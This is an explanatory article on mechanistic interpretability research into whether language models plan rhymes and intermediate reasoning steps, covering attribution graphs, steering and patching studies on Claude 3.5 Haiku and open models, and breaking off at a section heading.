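# Do circuits confirm what mental descriptions predict about language models? Rhyme planning and multi-step reasoning

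## What is an intentional-stance prediction, and how could a circuit bear it out?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. It can hold a conversation, write software or compose verse. People often talk about these models as they talk about one another, saying that a model knows the capital of Texas, or that it plans the ending of a second line because it wants the line to rhyme. Such statements are mental descriptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged them by the predictions they yield, and he called the practice of predicting with them the intentional stance.

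A mental description of a language model can be tested against what the model writes. Since 2025 researchers have also tested such descriptions by tracing the model's circuits, which are sets of internal components and the causal links between them that produce a given behaviour. Two small tasks allow the closest comparison. One is writing a rhyming couplet, where researchers can check whether the model picks its rhyme before it starts the line. The other is answering a question with an unstated middle step. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model may or may not identify Texas before it answers Austin.

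In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, for a rhyming couplet. They supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". From the model's internal workings, they concluded that it had "rabbit" ready before it began the second line. Later studies of rhyme keep returning to this couplet.

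### Three ways to predict a machine

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces Dennett's idea with a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would establish the machine's exact physical state and apply the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except when something simple has gone wrong, such as the computer being unplugged. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the materials, assumes that every part works as designed, and finds the move by working through the program's instructions. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the more everyday example of an alarm clock. Most people can tell when it will ring by looking at the outside, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, however, they would need physics to predict what it would do.

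The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was to work out which move would be best, given the rules and aims of chess, and expect the program to make it. This is the intentional stance, and *True Believers* describes how to apply it. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett's simplest example is a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. We can predict that it will go towards the cheese without a theory of mouse brains.

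Such predictions can easily fail. The predictor may be mistaken about the system's information or goals, the goals may not single out one best act, or the system may be less well designed than the predictor assumes. The stance can still be useful when it only narrows the options. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, and ruling out the rest makes a player's next move much easier to predict.

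Dennett also saw that the recipe can succeed trivially. Suppose we say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would predict that it stays put, and it does. The prediction is worthless, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. The same problem arises when someone sees that a line rhymes and then infers that the model wanted to rhyme.

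### What the recipe predicts for the couplet

For a language model, the physical stance would mean following currents through chips. The design stance offers little at first, because developers write the training procedure, and training produces the method the model uses to compose a line. We therefore start with the intentional stance. Finding a circuit then supplies part of the missing design.

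To predict the second line, we ascribe to the model two goals, which are the constraints that Lindsey and colleagues name. The lines have to rhyme, and they have to make sense. We also ascribe to it the relevant information, which is that the first line concerns somebody and a carrot and ends in "grab it", and that few English words rhyme with "grab it", among them "rabbit" and "habit". The rhyme severely restricts the end of the line but leaves the rest comparatively free. A writer who starts the line without an end word in mind may arrive at "His hunger was as deep as the" and find that no rhyming word will fit. A sensible writer would therefore pick the end word first and write towards it. If that word is "rabbit", a comparison is a natural choice, because it lets the line mention a rabbit while still describing a hungry man.

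A pure next-word improviser, by contrast, picks each word because it follows well from the ones before, and the rhyme makes no difference until the last word of the line. At that point, the sense of the passage favours words to do with hunger, animals and carrots, while the sound of "grab it" favours words in "-abbit" and "-abit". "Rabbit" fits both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, describes the circuit one would expect in such a writer, with one path for sense and a parallel path for rhyme that come together at the final word.

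An improviser and a planner can write the same couplet, so a good rhyme is little evidence of planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model. It answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign in its circuits that it had chosen "habit" early. Bad rhymes are not much more informative, since an improviser can get stuck and a planner can plan badly. The description "it wants the lines to rhyme" fits both writers equally well, but the stronger description, that the model picks the end word first and builds the line to reach it, fits only the planner.

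That stronger description concerns the order of events inside the machine, so it goes further than Dennett's method, which predicts what a system will do but leaves open how its machinery does it. In *True Believers*, he treats whether there is a matching pattern inside the head as a separate empirical question from whether there is a pattern in behaviour, and a circuit is evidence on the question about the inside.

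### How a transformer writes a line

These models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the line break. At each token's position, it builds up an internal state, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. This state starts as a code for the token, and each layer of the model adds something to it (Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers).

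Every layer has two main parts. Attention brings information into the current position from earlier positions, never later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software selects one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

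The model emits one token at a time, but this does not settle whether it plans. At the line break after "grab it,", the model only has to output the next token, "His". But attention at every later position can draw on the state at the line break, so that state could also contain information about the last word of the new line, six words after "His". A model that improvises does not need this information at the line break, because when it reaches "starving" it can use attention to look back at "grab it" and retrieve the sound it has to match.

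### Forward planning and backward planning

Improvisation means choosing the rhyming word only when the model reaches the end of the line. The alternative, planning, has two parts. In forward planning, an internal state at an earlier position represents a later word and causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, that same state also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

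Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, both draw the distinction, but they differ in what they can count as a plan. For Maar and colleagues, the early state need only encode some property of the later word, such as its rhyme family (the set of words that rhyme with one another). Hanna and Ameisen require it to cause a specific word or concept to appear beyond the next position. They also show how forward planning could occur alone. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" with or without that representation.

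Applied to the carrot couplet, the two hypotheses lead to the following expectations.

| Observation | If the model improvises | If it plans forward and backward |
|---|---|---|
| The second line ends in a fitting rhyme | Expected | Expected |
| The state at the newline position represents "rabbit" | Not needed, though "carrot" might evoke it | Expected |
| Altering the newline state changes the last word | Possible, if the model later takes the rhyming sound from there | Expected |
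| Altering the newline state changes the middle words to suit a new ending | Not expected | Expected |
| The second line leads to the rhyme even without the first line | No more than the topic explains | Expected |

The third row calls for caution, because changing the state at an early position can predictably alter the later rhyme even if that position holds no planning representation. Maar and colleagues reason that it could not. But an improviser may look back to that position for a sound to rhyme with. Changing the state there would then change the rhyme, although the state held only the sound of a past word and no choice of a future one. A change in the middle words is harder to explain without planning.

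The last row comes from a test that Maar and colleagues devised. They remove the last word of a finished second line and ask the model to supply it again without the first line, so that nothing in the text calls for a rhyme. If the model completes "His hunger was like a starving" with "rabbit" or one of its rhymes more often than it does lines written for other rhymes, the earlier words in the line were leading to that rhyme. Topic could produce part of this effect, since the model may mention rabbits after a line about a carrot without having planned to. Maar and colleagues therefore also push the model towards different rhymes from the same opening and compare the resulting lines, which holds the topic of the opening fixed.

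Nainani and colleagues combine the two parts into one demanding test. An internal component counts as planning only if it points to the future word and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the future word from the output. They return "can't say" when the future word is already in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it there, or when suppression makes the output nonsense.

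### The instruments

Single neurons are a poor place to look for "rabbit", because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers look for features instead: directions or units in the internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept. One way to obtain them is a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate part of the model in a form people can interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024. If *h* is the list of numbers that enters an MLP, the transcoder computes

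*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

and then estimates the MLP's output as *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. The *W*s and *b*s are numbers learned in training and *f* is a fixed function. Training pushes most entries of *z* to zero on any given text, and each entry that stays above zero is an active feature. A cross-layer transcoder does the same job across all layers; the one that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

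People name a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. This can show that some internal activity is associated with a concept, but not what the activity is for. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features they classify as planning features seem simply to represent a particular word in all sorts of contexts. A "rabbit" feature active at the newline might be part of a plan to end the next line with "rabbit", or it might be active only because the previous line mentions a carrot.

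The main tool in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanied the Haiku study, is the attribution graph, which researchers compute to see which features matter for an output. They first build a "replacement model" by substituting transcoder features for the model's MLPs. For one prompt, they then work backwards from the output, say "rabbit", and calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the result. They prune the weak links and group related features by hand. The graph is a detailed hypothesis about how the original model gets from prompt to output, but it cannot prove that the model works that way. It includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, which nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show information passing from the newline to the end of the line without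 explaining why attention went there. Lindsey and colleagues judged their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A probe takes less work. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's internal states, such as which word will end the line. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the model does no planning.

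Because of this gap between presence and use, the more telling experiments interfere with the model while it runs. In steering, researchers add or subtract a feature or direction and watch the output. Maar and colleagues calculate their directions from averages. To turn a couplet that should rhyme with "sick" into one that rhymes with "pain", they record the state at the newline over 85 opening lines of each kind and compute

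steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for "pain" lines − average state for "sick" lines).

They add this vector at one position in one layer and let the model continue writing. A changed rhyme proves that the state there can influence the ending, but not that the model relies on that influence when undisturbed. A large enough vector can also disrupt any model's output.

Where researchers steer a model matters as much as how strongly they steer it. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) splits the evidence for planned rhyme into three claims: steering works at only one position; that position is the newline before the line begins; and features for the planned word are active there. The first claim is compatible with improvisation if the effective position is right before the rhyme. Adding "rabbit" there directly influences the choice of the last word, and would do so even in a model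 that had never looked ahead. Jacopin also steers with random features and directions to learn how much of an effect comes from intervening at a sensitive position, regardless of what is added.

Activation patching replaces a model's internal state with one from another run, which avoids introducing an artificial change. In Jacopin's version, two poems are nearly identical, but the line before the one the model will write ends on a different rhyme in each. He replaces the entire state at the newline of one poem, at every layer, with the state from the other, and then lets the model write the next line. If the rhyme follows the transplanted state, something in that state controls it, and this conclusion does not depend on how anyone has labeled the model's features. Because the whole state is replaced, the experiment cannot show which part of it controls the rhyme. If the rhyme does not follow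 the transplanted state, the model may still keep the information it needs at another position, such as the rhyming word itself.

### Three checks on a match

When a circuit matches a mental description, the match counts for more if the description came first. Dennett's lectern illustrates the problem with descriptions given after the fact. A researcher who finds "rabbit" active at the newline and only then says that the model planned its rhyme has predicted nothing. Lindsey and colleagues took a partial precaution by fixing their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions. This protects the reading of a particular graph, but it does not show that anyone used talk of plans to decide where to look.

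The description must also rule out another circuit that the model could have had. "The model picks the end word before it writes the line" would have been false if the circuit had parallel paths meeting at the last word instead of a choice at the newline. "The model wants the lines to rhyme" is compatible with both circuits, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

Finally, intervening on the inner state has to change the behaviour in the way the description predicts. If researchers remove "rabbit" from the state at the newline, a model that writes towards its rhyme should choose another ending and write a different line that leads to it, perhaps one about a bad habit. If it writes "His hunger was like a starving habit" instead, then the state at the newline determines the last word, but the model wasn't writing the rest of the line to lead up to that word.

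## How did circuit analysis find a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the carrot couplet with its most likely token at every step, then traced the causes of the last word, "rabbit". They found important parts of the circuit at the newline position, before the model had written any of the second line, though they had expected improvisation.

### From "rabbit" back to the line break

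An attribution graph puts a number on every link. *Circuit Tracing* defines the strength of the link from feature *s* to feature *t* as

*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> × *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is how active *s* is on this prompt, and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of *t*. The links into a feature add up to its whole input, which is what lets researchers work backwards from "rabbit" to the words of the prompt.

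The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate features for rhyming with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". The rhyme features then activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit", which are active at the newline. When the model reaches "starving", the "rabbit" features at the newline activate another group that makes the model more likely to say "rabbit", and the model writes the word.

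Many words contain those vowel sounds but rhyme badly with "grab it". The full graph also includes groups of features that favour particular sounds earlier in the word, such as an "ab" to match "grab".

"Habit" is the more informative of the two candidates. The carrot alone might evoke "rabbit", but it has no particular connection with habits, so a "habit" feature at the newline suggests that the candidates came from the sound of "grab it", as the graph indicates. Lindsey and colleagues also see the pair as a sign that the model does more than predict its own future output, because it has alternatives available and pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. The argument depends on that change, since a system that only forecast the end of the line might also give some weight to two words.

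Models seem to store information about a passage at its boundary, so the position of the planned-word features at the newline is little evidence of planning on its own. In the same paper, features for harmful requests often became active at the newline after a user's message, and earlier research on other models had found sentiment stored at commas and dates stored at full stops. It is more unusual that the planned-word features were active only at the newline, since many other features in the study were active over a run of neighbouring tokens.

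One feature in a late layer works against the rhyme. It becomes active just before "rabbit" and makes that word less likely, while making the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues saw similar features before other words, including "Austin" in their question about Dallas. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

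The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it by altering features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku instead wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed the rhyme features and injected other rhymes. The features at the newline strongly influenced the probability of the last word.

In a more drastic test, Anthropic's researchers used a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The feature responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. When they injected it at the newline in place of the original candidates, Haiku wrote a line ending in "green". The line made sense, as Anthropic notes, but it no longer rhymed.

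These results support forward planning and partly rule out improvisation, in which the model would choose the rhyme word only at the end of the line and take only a sound from the newline. An improvising model would not need to represent a particular word at the newline. It could still have written "rabbit" when that word was suppressed, because the sound of "grab it" was still available and "rabbit" fits both the sound and the topic. If the newline supplied only a sound, injecting "green" should have favoured words that rhyme with "green" as much as "green" itself.

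Suppression also gives better evidence than injection about how the model wrote its own line. Injecting "green" shows that a word placed at the newline can determine how the line ends, but the model had not put that word there. The "rabbit" features were already active before they were suppressed. However, setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change an output, so researchers using this method often have to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. A large negative value does more than erase "rabbit" from the newline. It may push the model away from the word, and a model that improvised its rhyme but used information from the newline could respond to that push too.

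The unrhymed "green" line is evidence about whether the description "it wants the lines to rhyme" fits the model. Anthropic takes the result as a sign of flexibility, since the model adjusts the line to suit its new ending. But a poet who wanted a rhyme would notice that "green" doesn't fit and look for another word, and Haiku used "green" anyway. In the circuit, the sound of the first line helps to select the candidate words, and "green" is injected after that selection. If the model checks the rhyme later, the check was too weak to overturn the new word.

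Lindsey and colleagues then varied where they intervened. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one position at a time, and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

Injecting "green" is the more informative half of this intervention. Suppression usually multiplies a feature's activation by a negative number, and the "rabbit" and "habit" features have zero activation at the other positions, so suppressing them there would change nothing. Injecting "green" could have had an effect elsewhere, perhaps most of all right before the last word, where it would be closest to the output. It failed there, which suggests that the feature works as stored information that the model retrieves later, rather than simply making the model say "green" next.

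The perturbation experiments in *Circuit Tracing* held attention fixed at the pattern from an undisturbed run. If the rhyme experiment did the same, a word injected at a position that the end of the line did not already attend to had little chance of affecting the ending. The comparison between positions would then show which position normally influences the ending, but not that the newline is the only place where a plan could work.

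### Writing towards the word

The results so far concern forward planning. Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, for the word "like", to find out whether the stored word also affected the words before it.

The same "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like". They did this by promoting a group of features for comparisons, which become active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording in the middle of the line changed to something that could lead to "habit". This is direct evidence of backward planning, because it shows that the model wrote a comparison partly so that the line could end with "rabbit". The effect is hard to attribute to topic, since the word "like" has no particular connection to rabbits.

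Changing a single word in the middle leaves most of the line as it was, and "His hunger was like a starving" has no sensible way to end with "green". In further experiments, the researchers let Haiku rewrite the whole second line under each intervention, so it could prepare for the new ending. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word came up. Haiku changed the structure of the line so that it ended with a word that matched the intervention.

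The researchers then tested whether the effect held beyond the couplet they had studied closely by injecting the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 other poems. The injected word ended the line in 70% of cases (35 out of 50, if each poem received each word once). Few of these lines would have ended in either word by chance, so the effect is large, although the sample is small and covers only two words.

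One of the poems begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an injection, Haiku's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". After the "rabbit" injection, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." It kept the opening word but had the moon light a path, which made the rabbit fit the scene. After the "green" injection, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line drops the verb "illuminating" and uses "green" as a noun for the meadow's color.

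In another poem, about boxes of books, Haiku originally followed the first line with "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might". After the "rabbit" injection, it instead wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." The preparation starts well before the word "rabbit" appears, because the pages have to hop and bounce for the comparison to make sense.

Topic could explain part of this. Injecting "rabbit" may make the model more likely to write about rabbits in general, including their hopping. The word's position is harder to explain this way, because a change of topic would not by itself keep the word back until the end of the line. A third, more awkward example illustrates this. After a first line about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green." Nothing else in the line concerns colour or plants, but the model built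 a phrase in which an adjective can come last and put "green" there.

These lines come from examples that Lindsey and colleagues chose from the successes. One of those examples, with "rabbit" injected, ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word, and the 70% may include endings that are only close in meaning. Counting how often the injected word appeared mid-line would also help separate planning from a change of topic.

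### What an intervention can confirm

Some of the effects that a graph predicts are almost certain to appear because of how researchers alter a feature, so seeing them adds little evidence. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to many layers at once. If researchers simply added its contribution at every layer while the model ran, they might count the same effect twice, because a change in an early layer already affects the later ones.

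*Circuit Tracing* avoids this with a technique called constrained patching, which Lindsey and colleagues also used. The researchers choose a range of layers and calculate what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature altered. They hold those outputs fixed, so the alteration can't set off further changes in the MLPs within the range, and let the original model compute everything after it normally.

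Suppose the graph has a chain in which feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the probability of a word. If researchers suppress A, B is nearly certain to weaken. The strength of the link is A's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, so reversing the sign of A's activity reverses its contribution to B. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that the experiment nearly forces this result when attention stays fixed, and guarantees it for some choices of layer. A more informative test is whether C and the word's probability also change as the graph predicts.

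Interventions on the model might not have the effects the graph predicts, for two reasons. The model may have other mechanisms that are missing from the graph, and these may overwhelm the predicted effect. Or the later steps of the chain may exist only in the replacement model, which has learned to produce similar results through a different mechanism.

In the couplet, the links between features are weaker evidence than the words Haiku writes. The "rabbit" features at the newline feed directly into the features for saying "rabbit", so a drop in the second group after suppression of the first is largely built into the method, while the change in Haiku's output from "rabbit" to "habit" is not. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important validation, because outputs are easy to interpret and the method doesn't produce them automatically. By that standard, the rewritten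 lines are the best evidence in the study, because the original model had to write several new words in an order that suited the altered ending.

Researchers have some freedom in how they set up these tests. *Circuit Tracing* calls its choice of steering strengths somewhat ad hoc. Researchers often make an injected feature much more active than it normally becomes, and the paper suggests this is necessary because the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. They also typically alter several features together, try a range of layers, and report the layer with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether a mechanism exists, but less suitable for measuring how much the model depends on it without intervention.

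Broader checks of the method gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, so the graphs predicted these effects fairly well. The researchers also disturbed an 18-layer research model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the agreement fell over further layers. Such errors can build up more along a path with several steps, such as the one from the sound of "it" to "rabbit".

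### How far the evidence reaches within Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words the model planned, or that the model may not always plan. The graphs don't show which explanation is right, because the planned-word features would be missing in either case.

The 70% success rate measures how often an injected word determines the line's ending, whether or not the model had already planned one, so it isn't the share of rhymes that Haiku plans. In most of the sampled poems, a word injected at the newline could change how the line ended. This slightly favours the idea that the transcoder missed some plans, since the model seems able to use a stored ending more often than the researchers found one. But a strong injection might also impose an ending in poems where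 the model would normally have improvised.

Across the study as a whole, the researchers got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts, and they published cases that had worked. They describe these cases as existence proofs and call the collection a biased sample. One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a language model never plans a rhyme. But the published cases don't show how often Haiku plans, or whether it plans in the kinds of poem that the method handles badly.

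Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and on average 235 of its features were active at each token. The path from "it" to "rabbit" is a summary made by people, who grouped similar features by hand after automatic grouping proved inadequate and left out parts that seemed routine. A later post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, argues that limited size isn't the only cause of these gaps, because the training penalty that keeps most features inactive also favours transcoders that miss features in the middle layers. If so, a graph may show one direct step where the model takes several.

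The graphs also don't explain how attention selects earlier parts of the text. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model supplies "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". That is correct, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found a word that had previously followed "Aunt". The graph takes that search as given. In the couplet, it likewise doesn't show how the model determines, at "starving", that it is time to use "rabbit".

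Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding one circuit takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, which helps explain why the detailed evidence comes from so few poems. Maar and colleagues call Anthropic's study qualitative, and they looked for simpler methods that they could apply to many models.

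## Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments, because the model and its transcoder are proprietary. Researchers have instead tested couplets on open models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Five such studies appeared between August 2025 and September 2026, covering Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The number at the end of a model's name gives its approximate size, so Gemma-2-2B has about two billion parameters.

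The studies disagree mostly about what to count as a plan, and their measurements fit together fairly well. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism and find it in models with only a billion parameters. Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, find that the state at the newline controls the rhyme in only one of 14 models.

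### A small model at the line break

When Gemma-2-2B ended the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", Nainani and colleagues found no features that met their criteria for planning. They then inspected by hand the circuit behind "habit", a set of about 26,000 features that together restored at least 60% of the model's preference for the word. One group of features responded to sounds such as "t" and "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". The features that favoured "habit" had an effect only at the last step, which is close to what one would expect if the model were improvising.

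The result comes from one couplet, and the test counts only features that represent the coming word. It would have excluded a feature that stored the sound "et" at the newline, even if the model relied on that feature heavily.

Jacopin, in a single-author preprint, tested the newline directly in Gemma-2-2B and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The prompts were four-line poems cut off at the end of the third line, so the model had to compose the whole fourth line. In one poem, the third line was "She wandered in the dark about," and Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the newline after it.

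A word injected at the newline usually came out at the end of the line in Haiku, but at the beginning in Gemma-2-2B. When Jacopin injected "around" and suppressed the original rhyme, 703 of 720 lines began with "Around", compared with none of the 720 lines without an intervention. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

The intervention had no clear effect on rhymes in any of the three models by Jacopin's original count. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines had only repeated "around". When Jacopin counted only lines that did not contain the injected word, the increase fell from 17 lines to none. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data.

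The comparison with Haiku is inexact because Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a finished rhyme, while Jacopin searched for features that make the model more likely to output particular words. Such a search tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately, so it might miss a plan stored in another form.

Jacopin therefore also ran his activation-patching test, which needs no features, on Gemma-2-2B, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. The rhyme matched the poem that supplied the transplanted state in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model rhymed correctly in only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines, so if the state at the newline fully controlled the rhyme, the patch would have changed perhaps 350 lines, which is still far more than 11.

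The two newline states differed, so the position contained some information about how the third line had ended, but Gemma-2-2B barely used it for the rhyme. The patching test covered only this model, because Llama-3.2-1B rhymed too rarely on such poems for an effect to be visible.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues studied models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from four families, usually both the base version and the version tuned to follow instructions. They chose ten rhyme families and tested their steering vectors on 20 opening lines from each, with 50 completions per line. They tried each vector at the last word of the first line and at the newline, in every layer, and kept the combination of position and layer that worked best.

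Steering at the last word worked in all the models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering, and only the models that were worst at rhyming had a much lower rate. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

The rest of the line often changed too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions differ from the third word, well before the model has to produce a rhyme.

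In the regeneration test, a model supplies the last word again without seeing the first line, which shows whether such changes prepare for the rhyme. In all 23 models, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the rhyme they were steered toward at a similar rate. These results are the best evidence for backward planning in open models.

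Topic is a possible confound even in the steered version of the test. Opening lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" tend to differ in subject from lines that end in "wing", "sing" and "spring", so a vector averaged from such lines may encode some subject matter as well as sound. A line about golden light would then reflect a change of theme as much as preparation for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues replaced training sets in which one word was too common, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

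They also looked for the parts of Gemma-2-9B that pass along information about the rhyme. Attention in a transformer is divided among many small units called heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions in its own way. Steering the model at the newline pointed to two heads in layers 30 and 31. In one couplet, steering changed the ending after "And stood for years, enduring" from "every trick" to "sun and rain". When the researchers didn't steer at the newline and only replaced these two heads' outputs with those they would have had under steering, they reproduced 89% of the shift in the model's preference. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%.

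Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually near the end. That suggests the model has access to the rhyme all along and starts to prepare for it a few words ahead, which is earlier than an improviser would but much later than the newline. But four hand-picked couplets from one model are a small basis for a general claim, and Maar and colleagues leave open whether other models use so few heads.

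Jacopin objects to comparing the models because their steering vectors differ greatly in length (about 4 in Llama-3.2-1B and 116 in Gemma-2-2B), so multiplying them all by 1.5 may disturb some models much more than others. The objection has some merit, but each vector is the difference between a model's average states for two rhymes, which gives it a natural scale in that model. Adding it once moves the average state for one rhyme to the average for the other. In a small replication, Jacopin found that steering lowered the rhyme rate in Llama-3.2-3B from 60% to 30% but raised it in Gemma-2-2B. He fixed the layer at about four-fifths of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched all layers and found that steering the last word works best in earlier ones.

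### Reading the newline and replacing it

Ma and Rui distinguished the information a model holds at the newline from the information it uses there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

They first trained a probe for each model, a classifier that predicts the final word of a couplet's second line from the model's state at an earlier position. They collected second lines for 1,000 couplets to train each probe and tested it on another 200. In the largest model of each family, the state at the newline gave clearly better predictions than the state at the first word of the second line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In ordinary text, by contrast, a probe predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than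 guessing from word frequencies alone.

The newline stands out in the probe results for all three families, but a probe can succeed even if the model has not yet chosen a word. A state that encoded only the sound of "fright" would also help to predict "night", "light" or "sight". Ma and Rui counted a prediction as correct if the true word was among the probe's top five guesses, and for many rhymes a list of five common words would often include the true one.

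The patching test used five pairs of opening lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "bliss" and "joy", so the topic stayed nearly constant. The researchers transplanted the model's internal state at the last word or the newline from one version to the other and drew 20 completions per pair. When the transplant worked, the model continued "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that" with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". One patched model continued "The children laughed in bliss, until they all" with "became a toy", which rhymes with "joy" but makes little sense.

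The newline patch worked only in Gemma-3-27B. At layer 33, the new rhyme appeared in 63% of completions, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across them. When Ma and Rui replaced the newline state at all layers, the rate in Gemma-3-27B was 67%, and no other model exceeded 7%. Patching the last word worked in nearly all the models, with rates between 75% and 85% in the largest model of each family.

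Gemma-3-27B also gets the rhyme from different positions at different layers. In the early layers, replacing the state at the last word redirects the rhyme. This effect drops sharply around layer 30, where replacing the state at the newline starts to redirect the rhyme instead. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, and they traced it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that copy information from the last word to the newline. No single head had a measurable effect, and neither did the top three together. When they changed only what the five heads read from the last word, the rhyme changed to match in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline state.

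They repeated the main comparison with steering vectors and found the same pattern. Steering at the newline worked in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but still did not work in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. This agreement makes the contrast unlikely to be an accident of five pairs of prompts.

An experiment by Maar and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B is in some tension with this. They blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model performed poorly when both were blocked. When only one was blocked, it still rhymed and its lines still led up to the rhyme, but it scored best on the regeneration test only when it could attend to both. Gemma-3-27B seems to normally rely on the newline in its later layers, but it can manage without it.

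### Does the rhyme shape the middle of the line?

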